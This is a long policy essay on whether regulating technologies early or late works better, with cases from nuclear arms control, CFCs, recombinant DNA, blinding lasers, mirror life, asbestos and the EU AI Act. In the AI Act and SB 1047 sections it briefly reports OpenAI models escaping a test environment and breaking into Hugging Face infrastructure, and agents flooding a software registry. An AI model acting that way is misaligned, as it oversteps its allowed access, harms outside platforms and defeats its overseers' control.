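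Kennedy was warning about what would happen if policy failed, so the gap between 20 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. American guarantees persuaded some allies that they didn't need a bomb, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Some countries on the 1960s lists might never have built a bomb anyway. Still, many informed people in the 1960s wrongly believed it was already too late to stop proliferation.

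The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also an early measure for most of its members. In 1968 nuclear weapons were 23 years old, but a country that had not yet built one could still give up the idea with little disruption. Sweden, for example, had no arsenal to scrap and no army that depended on one. It can therefore become too late for the first owners of a technology to change course while everybody else still can, at least while the technology is as hard to copy as enriched uranium.

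Late reductions by the nuclear-armed states were even larger. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements paved the way for these reductions. The later treaties did build on SALT's methods of counting and monitoring. But warhead numbers kept rising for years after SALT I, and the cuts came only when Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy.

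The reductions came after decades of danger and enormous spending. A Brookings Institution study put American spending on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996 at about $5.5 trillion. Countries can also reverse reductions more easily than they can develop a weapon that nobody has built. The United States now keeps a single warhead on each of its land-based missiles but could load more on some. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

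### A lost chance, or none to lose?

The argument that governments missed opportunities to control nuclear arms relies mostly on American sources, including the Franck Report, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the 1952 panel's case for postponement and Kissinger's later regret. These sources show that well-informed people saw the danger in time and had workable ideas, but they can't show that the Soviet Union would have agreed.

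The other reading is that no opportunity was lost, because distrust made agreement impossible. The most direct evidence on this for 1946 comes from documents in Stalin's files and Gromyko's later verdict. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and that the period is a single case in which one large shock might have changed everything. Even so, both governments were building bombs while they negotiated, so it is hard to see how an earlier or better plan would have succeeded. Franck and colleagues were probably right that mistrust was the only obstacle to an agreement, but it was enough to prevent one.

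Distrust is a much weaker explanation for the failure to ban MIRVs. In the same talks, the two delegations agreed to limit missile defences before either side had deployed many of them, and satellites and radars could also monitor that agreement. The difference was that the Americans were ahead in MIRVs and wanted to stay ahead. Neither country had tested MIRVs before August 1968, so a ban before then would have stopped both at the same point. This makes it the most convincing of the three lost chances, though we can only guess whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a ban.

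In 1946, too, one country's lead made agreement harder. A new weapon is easiest to remove when one country has a few and the other has none, but the two then have the least reason to accept the same limit, because the leader doesn't want to give up its advantage and the follower doesn't want to make its inferiority permanent. SALT became possible once Soviet missile forces had roughly caught up, by which time there were thousands of warheads to limit. When rivals compete over a technology, they may therefore tend to be unwilling to agree on limits while it is still easy to correct. The exception is the period before either side has run the decisive test, but in 1952 and 1968 the test took place before either side had made the other an offer.

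## Where has early action worked, and what made it possible?

Nuclear rivals mostly rejected limits while their weapons were still easy to remove, but early action has gone better with other technologies. Governments restricted the gases that damage the ozone layer before anyone had proved the damage, biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and a 1995 treaty banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. Since 2024, scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror life, a kind of organism that does not exist yet.

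### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that the chemist Thomas Midgley helped to develop in 1928 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. By 1974 companies were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, much of it for spray cans. That June the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from that light. Molina and Rowland published this argument before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

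The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. This was relatively easy because pump sprays and other propellants were already on sale and often cheaper. But refrigerators, foams and electronics factories used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s world output was back near its 1974 level. Meanwhile, the scientific case seemed to weaken as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16.5% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

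In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which arranged joint research and further talks but put no limit on CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In September 1987 the Montreal Protocol committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused the Antarctic hole, so the negotiators relied on long-range forecasts of ozone loss. Within weeks, measurements from aircraft strongly indicated that chlorine was the cause.

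A couple of dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only around 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements, probably at a higher price. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, dropped the work around 1980 when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 when they seemed likely again, so the substitutes were partly a result of the regulation.

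The Protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members could not import CFCs from countries that had not joined, or later, products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs for everyone else would have had few customers. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change.

Halving CFC use would not have protected the ozone layer. One of the main CFCs lasts about a century in the air, so only about 1% of it disappears each year, and stopping the build-up would have required a cut of roughly 85%. The Montreal Protocol let members tighten limits on listed gases by a two-thirds vote, which bound all members without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

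In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues modelled the "world avoided" by the Montreal Protocol. If CFC production had grown by 3% a year, 17% of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The 2065 figure overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have reacted long before losing two thirds of the ozone layer. A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues is more useful because it covers a shorter period. It found that without the Protocol the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

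The 1987 Montreal Protocol was early only in the sense that it came before there was proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. CFCs had been in use for more than fifty years by then, and the ozone hole had already opened. Two biologists writing in Think Global Health, an online magazine, cite CFCs as a case in which rules came only after the harm. The European Environment Agency (EEA) included them in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), its collection of cases in which governments had mostly reacted too slowly. Most of the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040, but the layer over Antarctica will probably take until the 2060s. The treaty is a much better precedent for acting on incomplete evidence than for acting while a technology is young.

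### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists acted much sooner on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford first joined DNA from different viruses in 1972. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but they worried that a common gut bacterium carrying such genes might escape and spread.

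The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

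The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding, but that covered most of the relevant American laboratories. The NIH could also change them without a new law. It began relaxing them in late 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then scientists had tested some of the original fears. In 1979, for example, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself.

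The delay had little visible effect on medicine. A company made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Scientists bore nearly all the burden, in lost time and expensive laboratories, and some came to resent it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later said the pause had been a mistake.

Asilomar succeeded on a narrow question. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons in those years, despite having signed the treaty banning them, and no guidelines from a research funder could have stopped it. Voluntary restraint worked among scientists who relied on the same funders and journals and on their reputations with one another.

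### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

The diplomats who banned blinding lasers knew exactly what the technology would do, unlike the biologists in 1974. A fairly weak laser can burn the retina from a long distance, and surgeons can rarely repair the damage. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together eye specialists and military experts to study the problem. By 1995, a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser at arms fairs, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system.

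Governments adopted the ban that October as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It covers the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily, and they had other ways to disable a soldier. The United States had dropped its opposition a few weeks earlier and cancelled the rifle system as the talks ended. The protocol does not provide for inspections or mention production, so it depends on states having little reason to cheat. No army is known to have used such weapons widely since.

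Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets with little or no human control, take place under the same convention. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments gave themselves until 2028 to develop rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

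The ban on blinding lasers had to pass under the same consensus rule as any ban on autonomous weapons, so the rule can't explain the different outcomes. The major powers expect a great deal from autonomous weapons, whereas they expected little from blinding lasers. The lasers were also easier to define because they have a recognisable purpose, while autonomy is mostly software that an army can add to a drone it already owns. Outsiders watching an attack would struggle to tell whether a person had approved the target.

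Activists say some armed forces have already used drones that can strike without human direction, but ABC News reports that these drones have not been widely deployed. There may therefore still be some time to correct course. But each new use gives armies experience they will not want to give up, and any of the countries with the most to lose from a ban can veto it.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms of all these molecules. It could only come from a laboratory, because too many molecules would have to flip at once for it to evolve from existing life.

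In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, warned against doing so. Such bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and would probably miss many mirror-image molecules. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could feed on nutrients whose molecules are the same as their mirror images, and these nutrients are common in soil and in animals' bodies. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

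The evidence is indirect because no mirror bacterium exists to test. Experiments show that mirror proteins often fail to trigger important immune responses. But a whole mirror bacterium would also have sugars on its surface, and the handedness of sugars varies more in nature than that of proteins, so the bacterium might provoke a stronger response than isolated proteins do.

Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders and regulators stop research aimed at creating mirror organisms. They also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would leave most work on single mirror molecules alone, because some of these could become long-lasting drugs and chemists can make them without bacteria. Asilomar's main safeguard would not be enough, because even if scientists made the first mirror bacterium dependent on a laboratory nutrient, someone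 else could remove that dependence fairly easily.

A group of scientists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. The science journalist Tom Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that the US National Science Foundation nevertheless gave $4 million in 2019 to a project to build mirror cells. The 2024 warning had more effect, probably because it came with a 299-page technical report and the names of people who had worked towards creating mirror life. By mid-2025, two of the scientists who wrote it knew of no scientist still trying to create mirror life, and nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials had signed a statement against it.

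Institutions differ in how strongly they have acted against mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, and the chair of the Institut Pasteur's ethics committee said that nobody should pursue research to create mirror life. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The United States Government's (2026) policy on dangerous biological research bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) dates the policy to 28 July. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

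The ban does not cover privately funded research, and according to the policy, covering it would require a new law. As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror-life research by statute, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Microbiologists also object to the breadth of the American policy, most of which concerns ordinary germs. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

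The chemist Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks hard limits on basic research are premature. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has worked since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, and is still years from finishing. He proposes waiting until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Building a mirror version from scratch would be much harder, so governments would still have time to write rules and would know more when they did.

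*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) rejects this approach. It argues that there are few reliable warning signs on the way to a mirror organism, and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It recommends starting at once on treaties and laws, which take years, and involving China from the beginning. A Carnegie Endowment group (2025) would begin with a code of conduct and voluntary promises, and use these to prepare for government action.

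Zhu's checkpoint works only if researchers have to pass it. Adamala and colleagues describe another route that avoids it, in which engineers convert an ordinary bacterium into a mirror bacterium step by step, without assembling a cell from parts. Zhu replies that there is too little evidence that this is feasible. He may be right, but a lack of evidence is a weak reason to rely on the checkpoint when a mistake could be irreversible. His objection is stronger against limits on useful intermediate steps such as the mirror ribosome, which might greatly speed up drug discovery.

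The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Zhu calls a ban on creating dangerous organisms uncontroversial, and his critics want most mirror chemistry to continue. A ban on the final step would sacrifice almost nothing today, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts the technology perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Enforcing a ban may be harder. Attendees at a US workshop listed detection methods among the open technical questions (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026).

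### What the four cases share

| Technology | What people knew | How entrenched it was | Who bore the cost | How the rule changed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFCs | A likely mechanism from 1974, measured loss from 1985 | Over 50 years of use by 1987 | Chemical companies with other products, and users | Members tightened it by vote | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
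| Recombinant DNA | Little beyond conjecture | Two years of laboratory work | Researchers | The NIH relaxed it from 1978 | No known outbreak, and a large industry |
| Blinding lasers | Certain injury to the eye | Prototypes and a product on sale | Armies, which lost little | It has stayed the same | No known widespread use |
| Mirror life | Inference from biology and tests on mirror molecules | None | A few researchers | Scientists propose regular reviews | Nobody has created it |

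In each case, only a few people had to stop, and they had alternatives. DuPont had other products, the biologists had other experiments, and the armies had other weapons. Each restriction also left most of the useful activity alone, or a substitute was within reach. Early evidence and low entrenchment helped in some cases, but neither was necessary. Being able to revise the rules easily mattered a great deal for CFCs, where the first rules were too weak, and for recombinant DNA, where they were too strict. The ban on blinding lasers has worked so far without easy revision.

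Governments acted very late on asbestos, even though the evidence was stronger than in most of these cases. The asbestos chapter of *Late lessons from early warnings* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the sharp dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths at one textile factory. A 1930 British government survey of 363 asbestos workers found lung scarring in about a quarter of them.

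Britain regulated asbestos in 1931, but only to control dust in parts of the manufacturing industry. The rules did not cover the shipyard workers and builders who later installed most of the asbestos, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions by 1968. Britain did not replace the rules until 1969, although Richard Doll had shown in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. It banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, and it was still killing about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s.

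A few large companies dominated the asbestos trade too, so having few producers was not enough to bring about early action. Substitutes existed for some uses, such as insulation, but were poorer for others, such as brakes. The clearest difference is that the biggest asbestos companies had little else to sell. A ban would have destroyed them, and they fought the evidence for decades. The workers who were getting ill had far less influence.

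The EEA chapter cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer asbestos victims and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. By 1965, the link with mesothelioma was already plausible, and 67 years had passed since Deane's report.

### Two biases in the record

It is hard to prove that a precaution worked when no harm occurred, because the danger may never have been real. No epidemic followed the gene-splicing experiments of the 1970s, but later tests on mice suggest that the original fears were exaggerated, so the precautions agreed at Asilomar probably prevented little harm. The ban on blinding lasers is also hard to judge, because armies might have lost interest in them anyway. The case for the Montreal Protocol is much firmer, because some of the damage did occur and scientists could measure its cause.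 The strongest evidence that a precaution helped therefore tends to come from cases where people acted after some harm had occurred.

A second bias is that people looking for precedents usually start from successes. The features that successes share may be just as common among failures, or may be shared by chance. Suppose someone checks four successes for ten unrelated features, each present in half of all technologies. The chance that all four share a given feature is 1 in 16, and the chance that they share at least one of the ten is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. If the feature must also be absent from one failure, such as asbestos, the chance falls only to about 27%. The asbestos comparison is therefore only weak evidence that producers' other income matters.

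The EEA's collection has the opposite bias, because its editors mostly chose hazards that turned out to be real. Adding the successes wouldn't fully correct this, because the false alarms that nobody acted on would still be missing.

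## When does acting early do harm?

The European Environment Agency mostly collected cases in which governments acted too late. Critics of early regulation have collected cases of rules that came too soon or did more harm than good. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for example, argues that hasty laws are a bigger threat than the technologies that prompt them. The critics' best cases show four ways that acting early can do harm. An early rule can aim at the wrong thing, keep people from a useful technology, or stay in force long after it stops making sense. The campaign for it can also use up political support that a later rule will need.

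### A levy on the wrong machine

In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape, which let people copy music at home without loss of quality. The record industry had mostly tolerated cassette copies because each one sounded worse than the last. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which put a 2% levy on digital music recorders, between $1 and $8 per machine, to pay labels, publishers and musicians. The act also required a built-in lock that allowed copies of an original but not copies of copies. In exchange, people could copy music for private use without risking a lawsuit.

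The Act covered only machines with a recording function designed or marketed mainly for copying music. This exempted computers, which people soon used to copy their music. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) includes a recollection that five blank discs for music recorders cost about as much as 50 physically identical ones for computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was exempt too. The levy's royalty fund held over $5 million in 2000 and was empty by 2015.

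In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) use the Act to argue that governments are terrible at predicting technology. But Authors Alliance points out that any engineer in 1992 could have told Congress that a device that handles data can handle digital music. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (O'Scannlain, 1999), the appeals court judge quotes a Senate report that expressly left out the typical personal computer, and concludes that the loophole looked deliberate. Congress probably did not foresee how large the loophole would become, because storing one album took hundreds of floppy discs until MP3 compression shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size. The levy was small and computers escaped it, so the Act did little damage, but it mostly failed to protect anyone.

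### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI by use. A system that screened job applicants would face strict duties, but a spam filter would not. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks and many others. ChatGPT's popularity after its release in November 2022 surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

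Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, replies in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) that the gap was known before ChatGPT. His organisation and others had pointed it out in August 2021, and by that November EU governments were discussing separate treatment for such models. The final Act of 2024 has a chapter on them. The dates support Uuk's account, though he has a stake in it because he helped shape that chapter.

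Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) noted that ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament was still deliberating on the AI Act, which gave Parliament a timely chance to add new provisions. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, it would have had to reopen a finished law to add them.

The repair also left a defect. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but the Act still uses a definition written for AI systems with a specific use, which covers harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* applies the definition to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models damaged no physical object,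 so on a narrow reading OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but not an incident two months earlier in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages.

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, which had been the core of the 2021 draft. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Parliament approved the postponement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, citing legal uncertainty (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026,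 six days before the first high-risk rules would have started.

| Rules | Original date | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | In force, and since 2 December also for older systems |
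| Bans on AI-made child abuse images and fake nudes of real people | Added in 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | Start on 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU only delayed the rules without fixing the real fault, which is that they demand too much of high-risk systems. The law firm White & Case likewise expects little reduction in companies' work (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Meanwhile, the Commission is using the chapter on models, and by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So the rules that legislators added late are working to some extent, while the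 ones they planned from the start have yet to take effect. The missing standards explain the delay better than bad foresight does, but setting a deadline for rules nobody can yet follow is also acting too early.

### Nuclear power and the coal it might have replaced

When a rule holds back a useful technology, people keep using whatever the technology would have replaced. For nuclear power this was often coal. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants kills about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 2.8 for gas and less than 0.1 for nuclear. A large reactor produces nearly 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal, it prevents about 190 deaths a year, so a five-year delay results in nearly a thousand more deaths. If it replaces gas, it prevents only about 20 deaths a year.

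The United States sharply tightened its safety rules for reactors in the 1970s. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that the changes quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. By his account, new requirements raised the amount of steel needed for a given output by 41% and the amount of concrete by 27% during that decade. Those increases alone are far too small to quadruple the cost. Cohen attributed much of the rest to rules that changed during construction, which forced crews to wait and redo finished work.

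Later research attributes less of the rise in costs to regulation. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs of American plants in the journal *Joule*. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In recent plants, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. Regulators may still bear some responsibility, because a rule that changes during construction also creates extra supervision. In South Korea, where builders repeated standard designs, costs fell over time, according to a 2016 comparison by Jessica Lovering and colleagues. That result may support both the critics' case for stable rules and their opponents' case for good management.

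Estimates of the deaths vary even more. Winter and Bullock think regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives through air pollution. At the European rate of deaths from coal power, about 50 extra reactors replacing coal for 20 years would save 190,000 people. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, so the figure is possible if regulation was the deciding cause of around half the cancellations. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected in the 1970s, and high interest rates made long projects expensive.

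Peter Lang's 2017 estimate of up to 9.5 million avoidable deaths worldwide is much harder to believe. Lang assumed that reactor costs would have kept falling at their early rate, to about a tenth of today's level, but some early American reactors were cheap only because their makers sold them at a fixed price and took the loss.

Regulation probably caused many deaths this way, though nobody has separated its share well from that of other causes. The example is less useful as a warning about acting early, because much of the tightening came after utilities had ordered their plants, and the most wasteful changes were made to half-built reactors. A government that had settled strict rules before construction began would have avoided the cost of those changes.

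### Laws that outlast their reasons

An essay in Lawfare argues that premature regulation does more damage than continued study. One of its examples is the elevator, which attracted a large amount of case law and regulation despite successful demonstrations. Elevators spread anyway, so this is weak evidence of harm. The American law on computer hacking is a better example.

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1984, when few people used networked computers. It punishes accessing a computer without permission or beyond what the permission covers. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that, read literally, the Act threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. Congress amended it several times, mostly to widen it, and a bill to narrow it failed in 2013. The Supreme Court ruled out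 the broadest reading in 2021, 37 years after the law passed.

The mechanisms that entrench a technology can also entrench a rule. A company that has paid to comply wants its new competitors to pay too. Officials and lawyers build careers on the rule. The people who would gain from repeal often don't know it, because the technology that would benefit them hasn't been invented. A legislator who repeals a safety rule risks being blamed for the next accident.

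However, the harm from acting early depends heavily on the form of the rule, because some forms are easier to reverse. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, another of Chesterman's examples of acting too soon. Some researchers lost eight years, but President Obama was able to lift the restriction in 2009 with an executive order, without waiting for Congress.

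A bad technology can be about as persistent as a bad law. Leaded petrol, for example, took decades to remove. Critics also tend to overlook this by comparing a permanent law with a technology that stays easy to change. Persistent chemicals and self-replicating organisms may be even harder to reverse than a mistaken law, which can at least be repealed in principle.

### Spending support before the harm is visible

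The fourth failure affects the politics of later rules. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how organisations worried about the most capable AI models saw ChatGPT's release as opening a policy window. They pushed for rules on abilities that models did not yet have, such as helping with large cyberattacks or escaping human control. Leicht thinks the window was too small for these ambitions, though he accepts that strong evidence supports the concerns.

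He identifies two problems with acting early. First, to win support for strict rules, campaigners had to describe the danger vividly, and politicians remembered the vivid descriptions better than the caveats. Some came to believe that AI-assisted biological weapons were more imminent than they were. When evidence suggested that the current risk was limited, the campaigners lost credibility that they would need for later warnings. Second, a rule against future harm burdens companies with paperwork at once, but its benefits come later, and no voter's life improves in the meantime.

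Leicht's main American example is California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general for severe harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with the bill's author that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, so his stated objection was to how the bill chose what to regulate, not to its timing. According to Leicht, the bill's defeat left behind an organised opposition that had kept fighting even after large concessions and would be faster to assemble next time.

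Later events fit his prediction only partly. One year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that makes large developers publish their safety policies and report critical incidents. The dangers also arrived quickly, with OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face 22 months after the veto. If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, a campaign in 2024 was roughly on time. But SB 53 is weak where it would now matter, because it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

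Leicht says that waiting for a better moment makes sense only if risks grow fairly smoothly and give warning, and he admits that serious scholars doubt they will. He also says that campaigners who believed 2022 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

### Is prevention cheaper than cure?

Much of the appeal of acting early comes from the belief that prevention is cheaper than cure. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly in medicine than in technology policy. A 2008 review in *The New England Journal of Medicine* by Joshua Cohen, Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein covered 279 cost-effectiveness results for prevention and 1,221 for treatment, from research published between 2000 and 2005. Fewer than a fifth of the preventive measures saved money, a share similar to that for treatments. Vaccinating toddlers against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, a cause of meningitis,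 did save money. Screening all 65-year-olds for diabetes, instead of only those with high blood pressure, cost $590,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Giving antibiotics to certain children with heart defects before a catheter procedure cost more and made their health worse.

Prevention is often expensive because most of the people who receive it would never have become ill. If *c* is the cost per person, *p* the chance of the harm and *e* the share of cases that the measure prevents, then:

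cost per case prevented = c / (p × e)

If a preventive measure costs $50 per person and halves the cases of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, each case prevented costs $100,000. The measure saves money only if treating a case costs more than that. The same reasoning applies to an early rule that burdens a thousand harmless products to catch a single dangerous one.

Many preventive measures are well worth it even though they cost money, and Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein were disputing only politicians' promises that prevention would cut health spending. Their finding also covers only harms that doctors can treat to some extent. If a harm has no cure, the cost of preventing it can't be compared with the price of a cure.

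Barry Boehm's work in the 1970s and 1980s popularized software engineers' version of the maxim, that a fault in a large program can cost 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. In 2016 Tim Menzies, William Nichols and colleagues looked for this effect in 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. They found that leaving a fault until a later phase did not consistently or substantially increase the effort to fix it. They suggest that the steep rise may have come from older ways of building software, or may occur only in certain kinds of project.

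All 171 projects used a disciplined method designed to catch mistakes early, so careless teams might do worse. The study also measured the engineers' effort, not the harm to users before mistakes were fixed. Even so, it is a warning against assuming that mistakes always become harder to correct over time. Engineers widely believed this, but the effect did not appear in the largest test that Menzies and colleagues knew of.

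### Permission by default

If prevention often does more harm than good, the sensible default may be to let people build things and repair any damage afterwards. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this *permissionless innovation*, which his 2014 book of that name defines as the view that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". On this view, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to show that it will cause serious harm, and problems that appear can be dealt with later.

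His first reason is that people learn what is safe by trial and error, so a society that forbids errors also learns less about safety. He also argues that basing policy on worst cases means the best cases never happen, and that nobody notices the loss. Governments, he says, already have laws on fraud, contracts and defective products, which apply to a new technology from its first day. He adds that people adapt, as they did to cameras and telephones, through manners and education that no legislator had to plan. His favourite example is the internet, which the American government largely left to private companies in the 1990s. Winter and Bullock also think this hands-off approach looks better in hindsight than the 1992 recording law.

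Thierer has since worked on AI policy. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed the proposal from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

Learning from errors works only if people can see an error, trace it to its cause and survive it. Tracing the harm from leaded petrol took half a century. Winter and Bullock argue that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, so a technology that became comparably powerful would need some rules.

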